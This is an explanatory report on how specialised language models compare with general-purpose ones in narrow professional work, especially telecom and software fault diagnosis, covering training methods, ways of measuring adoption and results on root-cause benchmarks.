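# Forecasting the spread of specialised language models into narrow professional tasks

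## What is a specialised language model, and how would its spread be measured?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue text, answer questions or carry out instructions. It stores what it learns in numbers called weights, and its size is the number of weights it has, so a 7B model has seven billion. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models to anyone, for all kinds of task. The strongest of these at a given date are called frontier models. A specialised model is one that someone has trained for a single field or task, either from scratch or by training an existing model further. This may be as broad as medicine or as narrow as tracing faults in one operator's telephone network.

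*Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 models from 2022 to 2025 in medicine, finance, law and technical work, so many specialised models already exist. How much professional work they will do is harder to forecast, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a specialised model and what unit is counted. Forecasters often leave both choices unstated.

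### From instructions to training from scratch

The simplest way for a telephone company to get a model that helps its engineers trace faults is to write better instructions for an existing model. An engineer describes the network, specifies the format of the answer and perhaps includes a few solved cases. The model's weights don't change, so the same instructions have to be sent with every request. This approach works better than it used to. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" than further training. Sawers writes for Tessl, which benefits from that view because it sells tools for the software around models, but the email came from OpenAI.

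Retrieval adds a search step. Software searches the company's manuals and old fault tickets for passages that match the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. The model's weights still do not change. The company needs a reasonably well-organised collection of documents. When a router's manual changes, someone replaces the file, and the next answer can draw on the new version.

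In fine-tuning, the company supplies pairs of requests and good answers, and training changes the model's weights to make answers of that kind more likely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 pairs, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises anyone who sees no effect from 50 good examples to rethink the task before adding more. The guide recommends the method for classification, for fixed output formats and for correcting failures to follow instructions. Fifty tickets could plausibly teach a model to file faults under the company's own categories, but could hardly teach it about the network itself.

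Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes from adjusting every weight at once, and a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids that. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds on top:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the narrow dimension of A and B), the two thin matrices together hold 64,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested ranks from 1 to 512 on open models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the thin matrices could store. Because the original weights don't change, one server can hold many of these add-ons and switch between them. A specialised model can therefore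 be a small file added to a general model, and a company can make dozens.

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a scoring program instead of example answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the program scores the attempts, and training moves the weights toward those that scored well. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred problems, and sets three conditions that matter for fault-finding. Experts working independently must reach the same answer. The model must already succeed some of the time, so that training has something to reinforce. Lucky guesses must not score well, which rules out multiple-choice questions with five possible causes. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt provides about one bit of information, right or wrong, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA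 on an 8B model has about 3 million parameters, enough to store that information, and in the company's experiments it learned as well as full fine-tuning did.

If the company has plenty of questions but few good answers, it can get the answers from a stronger model, a method called distillation. OpenAI's recipe is to refine the instructions for a large model until it does the task well, record its answers, keep the ones that pass a quality test, and fine-tune a smaller model on those. The small model can then perform nearly as well as the large one on that task at a lower price. Distillation also complicates the idea that the two kinds of model compete, since the specialised model's training data comes from the general-purpose one.

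Continued pre-training changes the model more deeply. The model works through large amounts of a field's raw text, predicting each next piece, much as it did in its original training. This is usually assumed to take a great deal of data, according to *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, ran it on up to 20 billion tokens. A token is the unit in which models handle text, about three quarters of an English word, so that is some 15 billion words, or 150,000 manuals of 100,000 words each. Few telephone companies have that much text about their faults. Continued pre-training can also weaken the model's earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, a fully retrained model scored 0.545 on tests of those abilities, against 0.617 for one trained with LoRA. The method probably suits fields with much to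 memorise. *ADEPT* (2025), a paper on continued pre-training, puts medicine in that group and contrasts it with mathematics, which relies more on reasoning.

The last option is to train a model from scratch. Thinking Machines puts frontier models at upwards of a trillion weights, trained on tens of trillions of tokens of text. Specialised models built this way are far smaller. Yang and colleagues list BioMedLM, with 2.7 billion weights and trained on biomedical papers, and BloombergGPT, with 50 billion and trained on a large financial corpus. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, an enthusiastic newsletter piece, describes a case closer to troubleshooting. Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems, trained a model on its own time-stamped measurements and got better results when it left out public datasets. That model forecasts numbers and is not a language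 model, but it shows that training from scratch can be worthwhile when the owner has data nobody else has, a workload that repeats, and a team to maintain the model.

These methods can be combined, and it is common to add retrieval to a fine-tuned model. Specialisation in the strict sense starts with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, so it matters who controls them. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs there after January 6, 2027. Customers can keep running a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. Sawers noted that, as of May, customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further within the terms of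 its licence.

### A specialised product need not contain a specialised model

A specialised product is software for one field or task, whichever kind of model runs inside it. The telephone company could buy a fault-finding assistant made up of a frontier model, a long set of instructions, a search over the company's tickets and a connection to its logs. Its engineers would have a tool suited to their trade, although nobody had trained or fine-tuned a model for it. This seems to be the most common arrangement. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring for AI systems, as arguing that a small elite of firms now trains models more than ever while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

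Forecasts often fail to make this distinction. In April 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) described both retrieval and fine-tuning as ways to "create specialized models". In July Gartner (2025) defined specialised models as those trained or fine-tuned on the data of an industry or business process, which leaves retrieval out. The telephone company, with its frontier model and ticket search, would therefore count as a user of specialised models under the April wording but not the July one. In Gartner's *Domain-Specific Language Models*, retrieval is an alternative to a specialised model, and a revenue forecast counts the models together with the applications built on them. In August Gartner (2025) also forecast the spread of "task-specific AI agents" inside business software, which are products rather than models.

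TechTarget's *Generative AI models like DSLMs outperform LLMs in value* also reports a Gartner analyst's view that a "domain" can be an industry, a business function or a single use. By that definition, both BloombergGPT and a model tuned on 50 examples to write product descriptions would count as specialised. Size is separate from specialisation. The large labs sell small, cheap general-purpose models, so a company can save money by moving its easy work to one of them without using a specialised model.

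### Troubleshooting, step by step

Technical troubleshooting makes a good test case because it is narrow, expensive and involves a lot of text. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes it as a loop of observing, guessing at causes and testing the guesses. In one of its examples, an application cannot reach its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database is refusing connections. The table continues that example with an invented ending.

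| Step | In the example | What a model that only reads and writes text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Users get errors from the application | Turn a vague complaint into expected and actual behaviour |
| Evidence | Logs and measurements from both machines | Interpret what someone pastes in |
| Candidate causes | Broken network, or a database refusing connections | List them and rank them |
| Test | Contact the database machine from the application's server; log in with the application's password | Propose the tests and their order |
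| Diagnosis | The machine answers but the login fails, so the database is refusing | Draw the conclusion from the results |
| Repair | Renew the expired password | Write the instructions or the command |
| Check | The errors stop and do not return | Name the signs to watch for |

A text model can do the reasoning at every step, but it needs tools to fetch the logs, run the test, change the password or see whether the errors stop. A model that works in steps with tools is an agent. Even an agent can't do some repairs, such as replacing a cut cable, which needs a technician. Root cause analysis, which means working from evidence to a diagnosis, is the part that looks most like a text problem.

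Troubleshooting is less tidy than the table suggests. Google's engineers warn that a firewall may accept connections only from certain addresses, so the same test can fail from an engineer's desk and succeed from the application's server. In a serious outage, they want to get the service working as well as possible first, for instance by diverting traffic, and find the cause later. Often they can establish only probable causes, because several factors acted together or because reproducing the failure isn't practical. This complicates training, because reinforcement fine-tuning needs answers that experts agree on, and a company's old tickets will contain some wrong answers stated confidently.

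Google's chapter also distinguishes between a general method for finding faults and solid knowledge of the particular system, and holds that there is little substitute for the latter. General-purpose models presumably bring the method, so the case for a specialised model rests on system knowledge, some of which quickly goes out of date. The chapter lists recent changes among the first things engineers should check. A model trained last month won't have learned about last night's configuration change, but retrieval or a tool can find it in a log.

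### Four ways to count

Spread can mean the share of organisations that use at least one specialised model, or the share of model requests, tokens or spending that goes to specialised models. These measures can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical company might send 100 requests in an hour, with short, routine ones going to a specialised model and a few long investigations, each with many logs attached, going to a general-purpose one. The specialised model would handle most of the requests but might process only a minority of the tokens.

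| | Specialised model | General-purpose model | Specialised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Tokens per request | 1,000 | 50,000 | |
| Total tokens | 90,000 | 500,000 | 15% |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $5 | |
| Spending | $0.018 | $2.50 | 0.7% |

The company counts as one full user by the first measure. So it could be true of the same company that specialised models are used everywhere, handle nine requests in ten, and earn less than a cent of each dollar.

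The prices match the illustrative input-text prices in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), though the cheap model in that paper is small rather than specialised. Much of the gap comes from differences in request length. If the ten investigations were as short as the other requests, the specialised model would have 90% of tokens and about 26% of spending. The long investigations also limit the savings. Sending all 100 requests to the general-purpose model would have cost $2.95 instead of about $2.52, so moving nine tenths of them to the specialised model cut the bill by only 15%. Elbakoury and colleagues find the same effect in an example where only 2% of requests go to a model 25 times as expensive. Costs fall 17-fold if all requests are the same length, but only about 1.5-fold if those 2% are 100 times as long as the others.

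The measures also diverge in real usage data. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) tracks usage in tokens, dollars and users, using data on 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Requests in which a model called an outside tool grew from almost nothing in 2024 to 52% of tokens by April 2026, but their share of dollars rose more slowly because their price per token was falling. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the venture investor a16z, found open-weight models concentrated in the low-price, high-volume part of the market and closed models where prices are high. Open-weight models will therefore tend to have a larger share of tokens than of dollars, and specialised models, many of them built on open weights, probably will too.

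Each measure is flawed in a different way. Counting organisations gives a pilot project the same weight as a full changeover. Counting spending understates the use of cheap models, and it can miss a company that runs its own model on its own machines and pays no per-token fees. Gartner cautions that the effect of specialised models exceeds the direct spending on them. Counting models, as Gartner's July 2025 release and some other forecasts do, is weaker still, because a company can produce a LoRA add-on from a few dozen examples and seldom use it. Requests and tokens come closest to measuring who does the work, and it helps to have both. OpenRouter publishes both for each model, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out, so anyone can work out the average length of a request.

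A share also does not measure growth in use. Weekly volume on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026, almost 14,000 times as much. A group of models whose use grew a thousandfold over the same period would have lost more than nine tenths of its share.

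## Can a small specialised model diagnose faults better than a general-purpose one?

Most experiments on this question test only part of troubleshooting. Researchers collect the evidence, give it to the model, usually with a list of possible causes, and ask which cause is right. Small specialised models do beat frontier models on these tests, sometimes by a wide margin. The margin depends a good deal on where the test cases come from, and in most of these studies they come from the same source as the training cases.

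### Eight reasons for a slow 5G connection

*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduces TeleLogs, a test based on drive tests, in which a car carries a phone through an area and the phone's connection is recorded second by second. Most of the team work at Huawei, which makes network equipment. The drives are simulated using real engineering settings. In every case, the download speed falls below 600 megabits per second, and the model has to pick the cause from a list of eight, using the measurements and a table of antenna settings.

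Three of the eight causes are defined by numerical thresholds: the car is going faster than 40 km/h, the phone is more than 1 km from the antenna serving it, or the network has given the phone fewer than 160 resource blocks (units of radio capacity). The other five are an antenna that tilts too far down, frequent handovers between cells, interference from overlapping cells, two cells with clashing identity numbers, and a neighbouring cell that would have been faster. In one published example, the speed drops to 0.14 megabits per second while the phone is on cell 919 and recovers after it moves to cell 737. The trained model rules out the other causes (the car never exceeded 34 km/h, the antenna was under 100 m away, and there was only one handover) and concludes that the phone should have switched cells earlier.

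The first of two training stages was fine-tuning on worked solutions. Two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and QwQ 32B, attempted each training case, either by eliminating causes one at a time or by assuming each in turn and looking for a contradiction. Another model condensed the chosen attempt into a short fixed format, and the researchers kept the result only if its answer matched the known cause. This filter matters a lot because the two reasoning models get only about a third of such cases right.

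The second stage was reinforcement fine-tuning. The model made eight attempts at each question and got 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts then get advantages of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TelecomGPT-R1*, a later project on telecom models, describe this happening when a model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake in eight different wordings. Training on worked solutions first gives the model a chance of being right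 some of the time.

The table gives the share of cases that each model got right on one try.

| Model size | No further training | Worked solutions only | Reinforcement only | Both | Both, on a shuffled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.3% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 87.6% | 75.9% |
| 7B | 12.1% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| 32B | 18.9% | 49.5% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 93.2% |

The two smaller models began at chance, which is 12.5% with eight possible causes. Reinforcement learning alone took the 32B model to 91.3%, so it hardly needed the worked solutions. The 1.5B model gained little from either training stage without the other. Sana and colleagues give its final score as 87.6% in one place and 80.4% in another, without explanation. The best competing model in their comparison was the untuned Qwen3 32B, at 33.8%.

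All of those rivals were open-weight models, which makes the gap look larger than it was. GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' trade association, reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 scored 80.0% on TeleLogs. In January 2026 GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* listed GPT-5.2 at 75%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 57% and Gemini 3 Flash at 53%, each on 100 cases, with a standard error of four or five points. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 70%. Specialised models had improved too. AT&T's 8.3B model scored 96.3%, and Wang and colleagues' own 27B model scored 99.0%, up from 52.4% before their training.

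Specialised models' lead on TeleLogs fell from 62 points in the original comparison to 17 in the latest. It may have shrunk further, because Wang and colleagues compared their model with nothing newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, a vendor's test in which models query the data themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.925, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 both score 1.000. Wang and colleagues' model led the best frontier model by less on two tests of telecom knowledge, by 6 points on a general test and by 1.4 on one about open radio networks.

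In *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, Powell cites an earlier AT&T result, in which a fine-tuned 4B model topped TeleLogs, as evidence that targeted fine-tuning is crucial for operational accuracy. AT&T and Huawei jointly lead the GSMA group behind the test, so both have some stake in the results. The larger problem is that TeleLogs may measure something quite different from performance in real operations.

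### How much of it is threshold-checking?

Samsung researchers came close to the Huawei result with a different method and a very small model. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, SEKA-FT. It first condenses the raw tables for each case into a short standard form that lists top speed, number of handovers, greatest distance from the antenna, antenna settings and a few signal readings. The model then learns to write out four yes-or-no checks (speed, resource blocks, handovers, distance), discard the causes that fail them, explain its choice among the rest and give its answer. A 1.5B model trained this way scored 94.2% on TeleLogs, averaged over ten runs.

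Their comparisons show which parts mattered. With the standard form but no written checks, the same model scored 25.6%. With explanations but raw tables, it scored 3.0%, and with plain fine-tuning on raw tables, it scored 0.7%. The last two scores are far below chance, so those models were probably failing to produce a usable answer. The baselines look weak in general. Zhou and colleagues report 12.6% for the untuned Qwen3 32B, while Sana and colleagues report 33.8% for the same model on the same benchmark.

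Their account of the four checks allows a rough calculation. Suppose, as they do, that the eight causes are equally common and that a positive check settles the case. The checks then decide half of all cases and leave four candidates for the other half. A program that ran the checks and guessed among the remaining four would be right

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 62.5%

of the time. That is better than Claude Opus 4.5 did in January, with four comparisons and a random number. Most of SEKA-FT's remaining errors, as one would expect, fall on the causes without a clean cut-off, such as tilt and overlapping coverage, which leave similar traces in the signal.

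Wang and colleagues went further and wrote the diagnosis of their own fault cases, which use the same eight classes, as a fixed procedure that computes the measurements, compares them with thresholds, selects a rule and assigns a cause. They kept a worked solution only if rerunning the procedure gave the same result. An ordinary program gets all of those cases right, and the language model is learning to imitate it.

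Sana and colleagues respond that engineers have to write such rules by hand, and that the rules become too expensive to maintain as networks grow and vary. That is a reasonable argument for language models in general, but a test whose answers follow a handful of rules can't show that these models do better in cases the rules don't cover.

### Faults from another source

TeleLogs has more than 2,000 training cases and 800 test cases, all produced by one simulator. The model hasn't seen the particular drives in the test set, but the causes, table layout and labelling conventions are the same as in training. Sana and colleagues tried to check for memorisation by shuffling the cause numbers and the order of the tables. The 32B model's score barely fell, while the 1.5B model's fell by almost 12 points. Shuffling changes how a question is presented, but the cases still come from the same simulator.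 Wang and colleagues removed training items that exactly matched a test item, which would not catch a near-copy with slightly different numbers.

A competition provided a harder check. Zindi's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge by ITU* (2025) invited anyone to fine-tune one of three Qwen models for TeleLogs, and warned that the private test data would include faults whose records were structured differently. GSMA's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge Launches to Transform Network Reliability* quoted Merouane Debbah, who co-wrote both the Huawei study and *TelecomGPT-R1*, naming generalisation to unseen faults among the core challenges. In February 2026 an organiser posted the winners' and runners-up's results in a forum thread, *Evaluation Complete* (meganomaly, 2026). For the known test, the thread gives the scores that the organisers could reproduce.

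| Team | Model size | Known test | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpark | 32B | 90.8% | 47.6% |
| Netis | 32B | 89.1% | 31.2% |
| islab_snu | 7B | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Tele-LLM | 7B | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| gopher | 1.5B | 79.2% | 20.5% |
| TD | 1.5B | 89.6% | 12.0% |

Every model scored more than 36 points lower on the private data than on TeleLogs, and TeleLogs scores barely predicted the size of the drop. TD's and islab_snu's models were within a point of each other on TeleLogs but more than 40 points apart on the private data. A 90% score on TeleLogs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model diagnoses faults from other sources. The organiser gave no frontier model's score on the private data and did not say how hard that data was, so it is unclear from the thread whether a general-purpose model would have done better.

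In the 1.5B track, which used the smallest model, a participant pointed out that the winning team had found the cause with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and had used the language model only to write the explanation. The organiser replied that they had expected Qwen to do the whole diagnosis, but that the other entries in the track either could not be reproduced or did not generalise. The University of Minnesota's *UMN Students Earn First Place in Global AI Telco Troubleshooting Competition* (2026) described the contest as one about using language models for root cause analysis, but the best available diagnosis in this track came from XGBoost.

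Software operations show the same pattern, this time with a frontier model in the comparison. In *OpsLLM*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults in Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of many small services, by means such as exhausting memory or delaying network traffic. They used software to condense about 60 megabytes of logs and measurements per fault into a 20-kilobyte summary. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, only 596 of them fault cases, and then used 1,538 further faults for reinforcement learning. They first rewarded the model for naming the faulty component, and later required it to get the type of fault right as well. A small second model graded the reasoning only if the answer passed.

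| Model | 300 new faults in the same web shop | 365 faults from an outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| OpsLLM 32B | 79.0% | 32.3% |
| OpsLLM 14B | 56.0% | 21.1% |
| OpsLLM 7B | 41.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, untuned | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 21.6% |

On its own benchmark, the 32B specialist beats GPT-5.2 by almost 69 points. On an outside benchmark, it leads GPT-5.2 by 11 points and an open general-purpose model by only 5. The 14B version is level with GPT-5.2, and the 7B version is well behind it. The training still carried over to some extent, since the 32B model improved from 6.0% to 32.3% on faults it had never trained on. In a further trial on Train Ticket, another demonstration system, the 14B model correctly diagnosed 32% of 50 faults and beat every general-purpose model in the comparison.

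Strangely, GPT-5.2 does twice as well on the outside benchmark as on the web shop. The scoring may partly explain this. An answer counts only if the component and fault type match the reference strings exactly and the model places the fault at the right level (a machine, a whole service or one running copy of a service). He and colleagues found that several general-purpose models often identified the right component but the wrong level. They treated this as unreliable reasoning, but models unfamiliar with the testbed's labelling would make much the same mistakes.

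Being specialised was no guarantee either. Two models that other developers had tuned for operations work scored 0.0% and 1.6% on the outside benchmark.

### Real tickets and exam questions

*Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) describes SysDiagBench, a benchmark built from old support tickets at the robot maker ABB. It is probably the closest of these tests to an actual support desk. It contains the 2,585 tickets with complete logs, out of more than 12,000 that service engineers had found hard enough to pass to the product team. Simulated faults come with a known cause, but these tickets generally didn't state one, so GPT-4 extracted it from the experts' discussion and the final fix. The tested models saw only the problem description and the logs.

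Another model then graded each diagnosis from 1 to 10 for similarity to the extracted cause. A fine-tuned 7B Mistral model averaged 3.27, compared with 2.39 before fine-tuning and 2.52 for GPT-4. The result was notable in October 2024, but GPT-4 is now several generations old and all three averages are low. A larger Mixtral model gained little or nothing from fine-tuning, depending on the method.

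Reviews by ABB's own experts make the result harder to interpret. Ten experts reviewed a sample of cases, giving 53 sets of answers, and accepted the extracted cause with a yes or a maybe only 49% of the time. They were highly confident in their own diagnosis 32% of the time. Different experts' scores for the same case correlated at only 0.32, so the automatic grader's correlation of 0.20 with the experts is not as bad as it looks. Still, the 7B model was trained on labels that experts rejected about half the time, and the test measured agreement with the same kind of labels, so some of its lead over GPT-4 may come from matching their style better.

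*Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, by Kumar, Amin and colleagues at Hitachi, tested trade knowledge instead of fault records. Their DiagnosticSLM is a 3B Llama model given continued pre-training on 206 million tokens about cars, fine-tuning on some 72,000 examples, and a last round of training to prefer better answers. On 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for American mechanics' exams, it scored 45.3%, against 36.5% for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same Llama model and 46.9% for an untuned 8B Llama model.

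On that test, using a somewhat larger general-purpose model raised the score as much as all the specialised training did. The comparison included no frontier model. After continued pre-training alone, the specialised model scored 23.5%, below chance, because it answered C to 868 of the 876 questions. It gave usable answers only after the later training stages.

### When the evidence doesn't contain the answer

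Training cannot supply a fact that is missing from the case. *On the Limits of Automated Root Cause Analysis in Network Virtualization Scenarios*, by Romero, do Carmo and colleagues, examines this directly with NetPerf-RCA, a 2026 benchmark of 24 scenarios from networks that run on virtual machines. Two experts rated how strongly the logs and measurements in each scenario point to the cause. They rated the evidence strong for most network-card problems, such as a receive buffer that is too small. They rated it weak for processor problems, such as a virtual machine losing time to others on the same host, because the symptoms are faint and fit several explanations.

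Romero and colleagues tested three general-purpose models of 7B to 12B in four versions: unmodified, fine-tuned, with retrieval from technical manuals, and with both. Experts read all 1,440 answers. The team concluded that success depends mainly on the scenario and on how much of the cause is visible. This is more persuasive because the design favoured fine-tuning. The 500 training examples were expansions of the same 24 scenarios used in the test, so a tuned model had in effect seen the questions. The team had a single graphics card and tested no large model, so it remains unknown how much a frontier model could infer from the same faint symptoms. When the evidence fits two causes equally well, a model can at best rank them, and the useful next step is to collect more evidence.

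### Why training helps, and what these tests leave out

A short, fixed list of causes makes the task learnable. Real ticket systems have such lists too. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), for example, describes models for telecom trouble tickets in which the root cause is one label from a given set. After training on a few thousand answered cases, a small model can match patterns to labels without learning much else about networks.

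Training also teaches a model conventions that nobody has stated. The TeleLogs question leaves out how many handovers count as "frequent" and how much tilt is "too large". A model trained on 2,000 answers can infer these cut-offs, while a frontier model has to guess them. That advantage would presumably shrink if an engineer wrote the cut-offs into the frontier model's instructions, but the published TeleLogs comparisons appear to use the unmodified question. Private codes can also be explained without training. ABB's robots log errors as bare numbers, and Herrmann and colleagues replaced these with descriptions from a lookup table before giving the logs to any model. Private conventions are therefore a strong reason to train a model only when they are implicit in old cases and not written down anywhere.

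The last advantage is a stable format, which the SEKA-FT comparisons show most clearly. It is also the easiest to lose, since a software update that renames a column could remove it, and the competition's private data had a different structure by design.

Every case in TeleLogs has exactly one cause, drawn from a fixed list of eight. A model that has only ever chosen among those eight will presumably pick one of them when a ninth turns up, and may write a fluent explanation for it. Sana and colleagues leave cases with several causes and real operational data to future work, and Zhou and colleagues do the same for unseen faults and real operator incidents. Zhou's method scored 64.7% on a second dataset, but the data came from a laboratory network, which is still a controlled setting. Of these studies, only ABB's used ordinary support records, and even the experts in that study often disagreed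 about the answer.

A model can also identify the cause of a fault without being able to write the repair procedure. In *TeleCom-Bench* (2026), a set of tests based on industrial telecom work, eight models scored between 21% and 99.5% at identifying a root cause, but none reached 45% at writing the repair procedure. The model that scored 99.5% on root causes scored zero on repairs, in both English and Chinese.

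## What happens when the model must gather the evidence itself?

An engineer on call starts with an alarm, without the prepared evidence that researchers supplied for TeleLogs and similar tests. An agent doing the engineer's job has to decide what to look at, and a poor choice early on can make every later step go wrong.

The model usually has read-only tools for three kinds of data. Logs are the messages that programs write as they run. Measurements are numbers recorded over time, such as processor use. A trace follows one request through every service that handled it. The model repeatedly guesses and tests, as a human engineer would, calling a tool for each test until it stops and reports a cause. A harness is the software that carries out these calls for the model.

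### An outage two services away

In an invented outage, a telephone company gets an alarm at 09:04 because a third of its customers' top-up payments are failing. The top-up service calls a billing service, which calls a customer-records service run as three identical copies that share the work.

The agent finds that top-ups fail when billing takes too long to reply. It guesses that billing is overloaded, but billing's processor and memory use are normal, so it drops that guess and reads billing's log. Hundreds of lines there record requests to customer-records that got no answer. Customer-records has logged no errors, which could suggest it is healthy, but the agent also checks its traffic and finds that one of its three copies stopped answering at 09:01. The traces show that every failed payment went to that copy.

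The record of recent changes shows that the copy restarted at 09:01 with an old settings file. Since then it has been waiting silently for a database that the company has retired. Before finishing, the agent checks the settings of the two working copies and finds the new database address there. The restart with old settings came before the first failure and explains why only a third of payments fail. If the agent had stopped at billing's log, it would have named the wrong service, or named the right one without knowing what to repair.

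### How fast the scores have moved

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of logs, measurements and traces. Given a half-hour window, the model must identify some combination of the faulty component, the time and the reason, and it gets no credit if any element is wrong. Claude 3.5 solved 3.9% of the cases when given a sample of the data, and 5.4% when given the measurements engineers had picked out as most useful. It solved 11.3% in RCA-agent, a harness in which a controller plans the search and an executor writes code to carry it out. In *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), agents resolved a similar share, 11.4%, of incidents in running computer systems.

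*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 31.8% of OpenRCA in the same RCA-agent harness and 44.9% in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Roughly two thirds of the improvement since 2025 therefore came from better models and the rest from a better harness. The open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 46.1% in Codex. With two weaker models, RCA-agent still did better than the general harness on OpenRCA, the benchmark its makers built it for. On another benchmark, RCAEval, it averaged 5.1%, against 38.0% for the general harnesses.

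Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether agents can find the causes of 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across groups of machines. The agents search saved snapshots, although the launch announcement in May described the task as diagnosing live systems. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, a gain of nine points in about half a year. An agent gets zero if it misses any true cause and half marks if it names the true cause plus a component that wasn't at fault, so an agent that scores 56% may have found the causes of more than 56% of the incidents. Long searches didn't help much at launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%.

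*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models, most of them now old, could diagnose faults in two demonstration systems, one with 11 services and one with 41. The researchers injected 754 faults of 57 types and recorded what twelve standard diagnostic tools returned for each, so that every agent could investigate the same incident in its own way. GLM-5.1 did best on the smaller system, with 78%, and GPT-5 did best on the larger, with 68%. Both scored zero on the larger system's hardest faults, slowdowns in which every service looks healthy.

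Two further tests suggest very different levels of current ability. *ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) starts agents from user reports as vague as "users are reporting site issues", with six days of data and the source code to search. Traversal, which sells AI for incident response, built the test with researchers at Columbia and Cornell Tech. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools 90 cases from eight public datasets into a test called RCAtlas, excluding cases with several faults, missing data or no visible evidence of the fault.

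| Test | What the agent starts from | What counts as right | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | A half-hour window | Every element the question asks for | 46% |
| ITBench-AA | Alerts and a saved snapshot | All causes, with a penalty for extras | 56% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | A description of the failure | Component and type of fault | 86% on the small system, 68% on the large |
| ORCA-Bench | A user report | Every cause | 25% at medium difficulty, 10% from vague reports |
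| RCAtlas | The time of the fault and a list of components | The component, ranked first | 89% |

The models differ between rows, so the table gives only a rough ranking of the tests, but scores are highest where someone has cleaned the cases and narrowed the question. A telephone company with well-organised monitoring data and precise alarms should probably expect a score nearer the RCAtlas figure, and one whose alarms are no more specific than a customer complaint a score nearer ORCA-Bench's.

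### Where investigations go wrong

A model can name the correct fault without collecting the evidence that would confirm it. GPT-5 did this in about a third of all its Cloud-OpsBench cases. The researchers read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73 the agent had stopped at a suggestive log line without tracing it to its source, in 22 it had guessed between causes that still fitted, and in the other five it had proved the cause by a route the researchers hadn't foreseen. In one case an agent correctly blamed a wrong database port after a connection failed but never looked up the right port, so an engineer would still have had to find it. *DataTrace* (2026) notes a similar finding from OpenRCA's successor, where a large share of correct answers had no support in the evidence.

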